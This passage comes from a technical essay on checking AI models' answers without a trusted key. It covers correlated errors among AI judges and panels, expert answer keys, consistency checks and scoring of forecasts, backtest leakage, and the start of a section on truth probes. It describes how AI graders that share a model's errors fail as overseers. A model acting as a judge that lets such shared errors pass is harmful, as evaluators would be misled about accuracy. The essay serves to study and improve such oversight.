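Experts who scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them ranked the models in much the same order as the automatic scores, and so did an AI judge. This agreement supports the ranking more than the scores, because accepting the same false claim from all 15 models would raise every score without changing the order.

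Expert preference is weaker evidence than an expert answer key. Manrique and colleagues describe a blinded study in which sixteen American law professors preferred AI models' short answers to those of other professors. The models' answers may well have been better, but the preference alone does not show that they were correct. Some questions may have no single right answer. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to assess frontier models on executive decisions and found that the models fell short of expert judgement, but acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers.

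### AI graders that share the model's errors

Evaluators often use one model to grade another because AI judges can mark thousands of answers cheaply. How well this works depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two models fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured it using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, counting how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

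On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Some wrong options probably attract any competent model, so these figures don't show that the models learned the same falsehoods. Whatever the cause, a model grading another can miss the errors they share.

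Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge marked an answer right if it matched the judge's own. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 20% of questions, and suppose they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge correctly accepts 60% of the weaker model's answers and wrongly accepts another 12% (0.2 × 0.6), so the weaker model's measured accuracy is 72%.

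Now suppose the judge marks a stronger model, which is right on 90% of questions, including all those the judge gets right. The judge correctly accepts 80% of the answers, wrongly accepts another 6% (0.1 × 0.6), and wrongly rejects the 10% that only the stronger model gets right. The measured accuracy is 86%, which is 4 points too low. In the real data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. An evaluator who sees a low score might conclude that the judge is strict, even though it accepts every error it shares with the model.

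Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they agree on 87% of questions, they exceed that by 5.7 points out of a possible 18.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.30. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices.

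Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without giving them an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model did worse than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% correct compared with 51%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, so choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem.

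### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of AI judges can be safer than a single judge. If nine judges made independent errors and each was usually right, the majority would rarely be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators per pair.

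Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A panel's number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from one sample of questions to another as the panel's does. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

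The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when they could use the correct answers, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, which leaves 29 pairs where they were all wrong. Kohli calculates that they would have been right on 99.99% if their errors had been independent. An evaluator who sent only split votes to an expert would miss the 29 errors.

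The test makes the judges look somewhat worse than they might on questions of fact, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But shared errors also occur on other tasks and in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The table shows the results for 400 pairs.

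| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models to the six frontier models doubled the panel's effective votes and slightly raised the accuracy of its majority. The three-model panel was still the most accurate despite having the fewest effective votes, so an evaluator choosing a panel needs to look at both accuracy and effective votes. Hossain and colleagues did not identify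 why frontier models share so many errors. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for the small models made almost no difference on this dataset.

Confident errors may be the ones that judges share most. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two systems built to grade answers by returning probabilities instead of text. They took each system's most confident wrong verdicts and checked how three recent language models judged the same cases. For Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

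Many of these verdicts were ratings on a scale, and the language models tended to rate answers lower than people did. Part of the overlap could therefore come from the models using the scale differently than people do. The result is still a reason for caution about a common way of saving money, in which a cheap grader decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger grader. The stronger grader never checks the cheap grader's confident errors, and it would have repeated most of them if it had.

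Letting the models discuss their answers doesn't remove a shared error either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open-weight models rough estimation problems. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, because about nine-tenths of the variation in error came from the model's average error on each question, which all its answers shared. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left this shared error almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers would find much closer agreement and might take it as evidence that the answers were correct.

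An average correlation can also hide complete agreement on one topic. Suppose nine judges accept all 500 wrong tax answers in the running example, and each independently rejects a random 20% of the 9,500 right answers. The correlation between any two judges' errors is only about 0.17, which gives the panel 3.9 effective votes, more than any panel in the table. The majority would reject 2% of the right answers, because the random mistakes mostly cancel, but it would accept all 500 wrong ones. The measured accuracy would be 98%.

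### When a second model helps

Tan and colleagues found that a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of another's consistent errors. Much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from differences in what was counted. Suppose a model consistently gets 1,000 questions wrong, and a second model gets 700 of them right. The second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 180 of the other 300, but does so consistently on only 96. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the models agree on 180 of the 300 questions that both get wrong, or 60%. By Tan and colleagues' measure, the second model repeats 96 of the 1,000 consistent errors, or 9.6%.

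The tasks differ too. Tan and colleagues asked for free-text answers, which can be wrong in many different ways. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where two wrong models often pick the same answer by chance. Kohli's 0.391 is a correlation over all the questions, not a share of errors. These figures aren't interchangeable, and an evaluator needs to measure the overlap on the questions that matter for the intended use.

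A second model is useful for finding errors if it repeats few of the first model's. Suppose it repeats 50 of the 500 tax errors in the running example and gets 20% of the other 9,500 questions wrong. The two models then disagree on 450 of the first model's wrong answers and 1,900 of its right ones. About 19% of these disputed answers are wrong, compared with 5% in a random sample, so they are a good place to start checking. An evaluator who checks only the disputed answers will still miss the 50 errors that both models make.

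Juries of models can also choose better answers than repeated sampling. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), several models solved each problem without seeing one another's work or the candidate answers. A model acting as a judge, by contrast, reads an answer that may persuade it. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate solutions for each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer solved 11 problems, while taking the answer the jury favoured solved 17. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

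Liu also estimated how often the whole jury would settle on the same wrong answer:

chance of a shared wrong answer = chance that all the models are wrong × sᴹ

where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is 0.6, they all give that answer on 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or about 2.6%, of questions. In Liu's tests, this never happened on the AIME problems. It happened on 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broad test in which most questions have ten options. Some of the latter may reflect faults in the answer key. Free-form mathematics seems to suit juries well because wrong answers have so many ways to differ.

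The same pattern has appeared in medicine. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families were nearly always right, but gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest questions. The errors were mostly on questions that involved probability or changing scientific knowledge. The study could not determine whether overlapping training data caused the shared errors.

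### How many expert labels a judge can save

Evaluators who don't fully trust an AI judge can have it mark every answer, have an expert mark a random sample, and use the sample to estimate and remove the judge's bias. They hope to need far fewer expert labels this way than if they relied on the expert alone. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

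The running example shows where the half comes from. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of expert labels that the evaluator still needs is

1 − r²

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The model is right on 95% of questions. Suppose the judge's verdicts are also right 95% of the time. In the best case, the judge never accepts a wrong answer, and its mistakes all consist of rejecting right ones. Then r² is about 0.47, and the evaluator needs about 53% as many expert labels, or 530 instead of 1,000. For a model with accuracy a and an equally accurate judge, the best possible share works out at 1 / (2a), which falls towards one half as a approaches 100%.

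A judge that shares the tax error accepts every answer. Since 95% of the answers are right, its verdicts are also right 95% of the time. But because it gives every answer the same verdict, it can't help identify the wrong ones, and the evaluator still needs all 1,000 expert labels. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore save very different amounts of expert labelling.

A judge that is clearly better than the model can save more than half, but an evaluator testing one of the strongest models available has no better model to use as a judge.

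### Building an independent answer key

The safest answer key comes from experts who work out each answer before seeing the model's. The expert receives only the question, finds the answer in a primary source, and records the answer, the source and the date. The evaluator then compares the expert's answer with the model's. This order protects the expert from persuasive arguments like those that misled Wen and colleagues' graders. It also makes the expert look up the current tax deadline, whereas an expert shown 31 March first might approve it because it looks familiar.

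The expert should not use a chatbot while preparing the key, since it may share the model's mistake. This is a practical concern because many professionals already use AI at work, including about a third of the 3,152 employees Manrique and colleagues surveyed in Colombia's judicial system. A key can also include AI labels openly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 items used to test AI judges of code quality, and a model calibrated on the experts' scores labelled the other 39. For most items, a judge's high agreement with the key therefore means that it agrees with another model. The paper acknowledges this, but readers of a headline accuracy figure could easily miss it.

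For software, the evaluator can run the code. Whoever writes the tests should work from the specification, before reading the program. Wen and colleagues' graders wrote only a few simple tests, and the trained model's programs often passed all of them but failed the full set. Good tests include large, empty and unusual inputs. The evaluator can also compare the program's output with that of a slow, simple program that is easier to verify. If the model under test also writes the tests, the same misreading of the specification can appear in both the program and the tests and go unnoticed.

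Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. A proof checker verifies each step mechanically, so the proof can come from an untrusted model. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. For example, someone might prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

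Measurement can settle questions about the physical world. Fifteen of Fortuna and Bertalanič's problems were about the number of objects in a container, which anyone with the container could count. A laboratory can check a predicted melting point by measuring it. The answer key should record the margin of error, so that the evaluator doesn't mark a prediction wrong for differing by less than the instrument can detect.

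Where the key depends on expert judgement, at least two experts should answer each question separately. In Manrique and colleagues' project, reviewers edited 93% of the final questions at least once, but a single specialist reviewed most areas of law, including tax. If that specialist had misunderstood a tax rule, nobody else was assigned to catch it. Two independent answers would also give a rough measure of the key's quality. Suppose each question has one right answer and two experts disagree on 8% of the questions. At least one expert is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 4%. It could be higher because they may also make the same mistakes, especially if they trained at the same institution or rely on the same textbook.

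The evaluator should keep both answers and the reasons for them, even after a third expert settles the disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch report results separately for cases where the human raters agreed and cases where they did not. This lets an evaluator see whether a model's apparent errors fall mostly on disputed questions or on ones where the experts independently reached the same answer. The evaluator should first examine the apparent errors on questions where the experts agreed, particularly if every AI judge approved the model's answer.

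## Checking answers against each other and against later events

Experts can write an answer key only for questions that someone can already answer. Nobody can look up who will win next year's election, or the true value of a chess position that no human fully understands. An evaluator can still test a model on such questions by comparing its answers with one another or by waiting for events to settle them.

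### Answers that have to fit together

Software engineers use a method called metamorphic testing when they can't tell whether a program's output is correct. They run the program on several related inputs and check whether the outputs have the relationship that correct outputs would have. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this to AI models. The evaluator chooses inputs x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P, knowing that the correct answers must then stand in a relation Q. A model f is consistent if

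P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

For example, a team has to survive the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

Unlike resampling, comparing a model's answers to related questions can catch an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model always answers that someone earning €50,000 owes €9,000 in tax, and that someone earning €51,000 in otherwise identical circumstances owes €8,900. If the law never lets tax fall as income rises, at least one of the answers is wrong. The evaluator doesn't need to know either correct amount, only how the two must be related.

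Fluri and colleagues started with chess, because chess engines already play far better than people. They gave one engine, Leela Chess Zero, pairs of positions that should have the same value. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
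| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

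Language models did much worse at forecasting. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of pairs of an event and its negation, and on 12.5% of sets of paraphrases. It failed 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut negation failures to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose to 17.3%. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass another.

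The third area was law, where people often disagree about the right decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects and for versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Anyone can see that something is wrong without deciding who deserves bail. These models are long out of date, so their failure rates matter less than the method.

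### Scoring inconsistent forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten different checks on a common scale. Three of the main ones are:

- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction: P(A and B) can't be higher than P(A) or P(B), or lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

Their score treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. In this market, a trader who moves a price earns the logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

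−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation. The true probabilities must add up to 100%, so the model's two errors total at least 20 percentage points, and at least one is 10 points or more. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 60% and 40%, which earns 0.043 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60% would give a profit of about 0.01.

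They then tested whether less consistent forecasters were also less accurate once the outcomes were known. The forecasters used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The table shows how strongly the profit on each check correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better).

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news reports |
|---|---|---|
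| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Consistency was therefore only a slightly better guide to accuracy than general ability, apart from a few checks such as conditional probability. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

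### Results for newer models

Newer models still make inconsistent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). For questions with three or more possible outcomes, the total was off by about 47 points.

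One simple way to repair inconsistent forecasts is to move them to the nearest consistent values. Forecasts of 70% for an event and 50% for its opposite become 60% and 40%, which lowers their combined squared error by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. But if the event's true probability was 70%, the repair has made a correct forecast worse. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, this method removed every inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Another method had a language model without special training reconcile the forecasts. This also removed every inconsistency, but it worsened the Brier score by 4%.

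Yuan and colleagues did better by training a model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts before revising them. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from pooling evidence rather than from consistency itself.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from incoherence in 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. The profit was about 100 times larger for the least coherent model than for the most coherent one, while all the models' Brier scores fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Ranking the models by profit and by Brier score still gave largely the same order (rank correlation 0.91). Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so an evaluator who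 tests only prompts without such details may underestimate it.

Comparisons between models don't tell an evaluator which of one model's answers to doubt. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, looked at this directly in seven recent models, using the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

For example, X might be a claim reported by a source, and z might be whether the source is careful or careless. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer for P(X) with the value implied by the other answers. The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions.

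Within every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Even when Gemini's two answers nearly matched, its direct answer was off by the equivalent of about 10 percentage points near 50%.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found no such link within a model for known medical mistakes. The results may differ because Potash's prompts contained all the evidence the model needed, so the errors came from bad reasoning. Known medical mistakes are more likely to come from something false that the model learned, and a model can reason correctly from a false belief.

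### Why coherent answers can be wrong

Coherence requires only that a model's answers could all be right together, so coherent forecasts can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives 10% to an event and 90% to its negation, but events of this kind happen 20% of the time. The forecasts add up to 100% and the trader's guaranteed profit is zero, yet both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points. More logical checks may not help, because logic doesn't rule out a 10% probability for the event. Andrews and Sarkar point out that even a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

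The same applies to facts. A model that learned the old tax deadline of 31 March may also answer that a return filed on 10 April is late and that a taxpayer has no time left in April. These answers are consistent with each other because all of them would be right under the old law. A model that reasons poorly might contradict itself and fail the check, while one that reasons better passes with the same false belief. Consistency checks may therefore become less useful for finding false beliefs as models get better at reasoning.

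These checks can still reveal a consistent error if it conflicts with another of the model's answers. A model that has learned both deadlines might give the old one when asked for the date, but use the new one when asked whether a particular return is late. Faulty calculations can also produce conflicts, as in the example where tax fell as income rose.

Comparing answers can also reveal some uniform errors. If a model overstates every probability by three percentage points, its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 106%. But the hospital model described earlier, whose estimates were all three points too low, would pass this check if it calculated the chance of not returning by subtracting its estimate from 100%.

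Passing these checks means less if the developer trained the model on them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty for incoherence and cites several studies in which training made probabilities more coherent. An evaluator should therefore include relations that the developer is unlikely to have used in training.

The relations also have to be correct. Yuan and colleagues had one AI model write related questions and another filter them, then reviewed 50 approved groups of each of three types by hand. They found no faulty groups, but with only 50 checked per type, the true fault rate for each type could still be almost 6%.

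### Registering predictions

Later events can expose the false 10% that passed every logical check. Before anyone knows the outcome, the evaluator records the question, the model's probability, the exact model version and prompt, and any search tools used. The record also names the source that will settle the question and the date for checking it. Giving a copy to a third party prevents anyone from changing the record later. The evaluator should keep every forecast, because dropping questions that later seem unclear can remove the model's worst mistakes.

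When the date arrives, someone who has not seen the forecasts judges whether each event happened, and the evaluator calculates calibration and the Brier score as for any other questions. According to the sample-size formula given earlier, about 85 independent events are enough to detect that events forecast at 10% actually happen 20% of the time.

Tax advice can also be checked this way. A firm could record the model's answers for 200 clients and wait for the tax authority to assess their returns. This works only if the authority checks the relevant entries, because a return accepted without checking doesn't show that the advice was right.

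### Why past questions leak

Waiting for outcomes can take years, so researchers often use backtests, in which they ask a model to forecast past events as if they had not yet happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak into such a test.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes". A model with access to the test date can therefore infer that the answer is "no". In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

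Search tools are another source of leakage. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what people became interested in later. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

A model may have learned about events after its official training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting once the prompt gave its cutoff as November. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting and the model could have guessed the date. Asking a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that such instructions fail to reproduce real ignorance.

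A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test can mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the earlier events, probably because they knew more about the period just before their cutoffs. The paper recommends looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose training ended before the events.

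They also show that a small leak can have a large effect. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the actual outcome, it removes this share of the squared error:

w(2 − w)

For example, suppose that without leaked information a model would give 30% to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to 100% raises it to 65% and cuts the error by three-quarters, to about 0.12. The reduction is largest where the forecast would have been most wrong without the leak. A leaky backtest therefore tends to hide the confident errors that an evaluator is looking for.

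### Forecasts that depend on the same event

If an evaluator asks whether each of 100 cardinals will become pope, a single conclave settles all 100 forecasts. Many questions about American policy in 2025 also depended on one event, the 2024 election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model could top a ranking of such forecasts by betting everything on one candidate and getting lucky.

Correlated outcomes reduce the effective number of questions, just as correlated errors reduce a panel's effective votes. Suppose 200 questions fall into ten groups of 20, and outcomes within a group have an average correlation of 0.3. Each group counts as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3 independent questions, so the effective number is about 30, well short of the 85 needed to tell 10% from 20%. The evaluator would do better to spread the questions over different countries, subjects and dates.

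*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) used a live event to avoid leakage. Four models forecast all 104 matches, and the benchmark scored their calibration separately from their betting profits. The 104 matches are only slightly more than the 85 events needed for a single confidence level, and the forecasts covered many levels.

### How well AI systems forecast

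The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI notes, this means the answers can't be in the training data. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and half from templates filled with data such as share prices.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*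 adds that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison.

Most of these systems are also given the market's forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a system would get by copying the market price it was shown. The index in the table is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), with an adjustment for difficulty.

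| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Dominus published this result with the code on a forum, without peer review. A good score on market questions may therefore be little evidence of what the model would have predicted without the price, so an evaluator looking for the model's own errors should withhold it.

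None of these figures measures calibration directly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested it on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, while superforecasters typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. The paper argues that calibration is a particular weakness of language models, since superforecasters' calibration error is only about 3 to 5 points. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* describes frontier models as systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly worse than predicting the base rate. But the models in that test are about a year old, and Brier scores from different sets of questions are only roughly comparable.

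Some forecasting systems apply statistical corrections to their probabilities after producing them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from the investment firm Bridgewater. A correction that depends only on the stated probability can fix an average bias, but it would treat the 500 tax questions in the running example the same as the other 9,500. It can also make forecasts less consistent with each other. When Yuan and colleagues applied one such correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts, violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100% rose by 28%.

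### Predicting unpublished experiments

Unpublished scientific experiments let an evaluator check a model's predictions in days, instead of the years that political outcomes take, and on subjects the evaluator chooses. A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not published it can seal the result. The evaluator gives the model a full description of the method and records its prediction, and the laboratory then reveals the result. The prediction can't affect the outcome because the experiment is already finished.

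Replications are especially useful for finding consistent errors. Suppose many papers report that a treatment works, but a new and much larger trial finds that it doesn't. A model that has learned the published claim will probably predict success with high confidence every time. The trial's sealed result can expose the error even if every expert who might have written the answer key also believed the claim.

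The evaluator should ask for more than the direction of the effect, because a guess is right half the time. The model can also give a range with a stated 90% chance of containing the result. Suppose it does this for 40 independent experiments, and only 28 results fall inside its ranges instead of the expected 36. If the 90% figure were accurate, 28 or fewer would do so less than once in 2,000 such tests.

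Leakage is still possible, because researchers may have described the result in a conference talk, a grant report or a preprint. The evaluator should therefore ask the laboratory what it has made public and switch off the model's search tools. The laboratory should also supply every experiment it finished in a given period. If it supplies only those it plans to publish, striking results will be overrepresented, and a model that always predicts an effect will look better than it is.

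### When outcomes come too late or not at all

Outcomes are often known only after the decision they were meant to inform. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a system to its main ranking, and developers may release several generations of models before a five-year forecast can be scored. The evaluator then learns about a model that few people still use. A newer model may share its errors, but the evaluator would have to ask the newer model the same questions to find out.

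Rare events provide few cases to check a model against. If a model gives each of 50 dams a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of failure, the expected number of failures in ten years is 0.5. If the true risk is three times higher, the expected number is 1.5, but there is still a 22% chance that no dam fails. Ten years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the model was right.

People also act on forecasts, which can change the outcomes used to check them. Suppose a hospital's model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of returning within a month. The hospital gives them extra care, which halves the risk, and about 200 return instead of 400. The model appears to have overestimated the risk by 20 percentage points. Similarly, if engineers repair a dam after a warning and the dam doesn't fail, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right. Fluri and colleagues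 make a similar point about bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a suspect kept in jail would have committed another crime if released.

Keeping the forecasts from decision-makers avoids this problem but withholds warnings that might be right. If the benefit of acting is uncertain, a hospital can choose at random which patients get the extra care and score the model on the others. It can't ethically do this when the treatment is known to prevent serious harm. Some safety judgements are even harder to check, because an evaluator must make them before the outcome is known, and the outcome could be a disaster.

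## Looking inside the model

Most of the checks so far use only what the model writes. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can also examine what it computes while producing an answer. For every token it processes, the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and produces 5,376 numbers per token at each one. If those numbers differ between right and wrong answers, an evaluator could use them to detect an error that the model repeats every time. Outside evaluators can do this only with models whose weights are public, so for most commercial systems they depend on the developer.

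### Why a model might repeat a wrong answer

Suppose a model always gives 31 March as the tax deadline, but the correct date is 30 April. It may have hidden knowledge, meaning its activations represent 30 April as correct but the prompt or its training leads it to write 31 March. A perfect reading of the activations would show this conflict and might supply the right date.

The model may instead have internal uncertainty that its answer doesn't show. If its training text contained both dates, its activations may carry weak evidence for each, even though the answer sounds certain. Even a perfect reading of those activations would show only that the answer needs checking, not which date is right.

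The model may instead have a false belief. "Belief" here means what a model treats as true across the tasks it performs, and implies nothing about whether the model has a mind. A model with a false belief about the deadline represents 31 March just as it represents correct dates, so even a perfect reading of its internals would classify the answer as true.

### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

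1. They collect statements with known labels, such as true and false claims about which country a city is in. Adding negated statements stops the probe from learning that "not" signals a falsehood.
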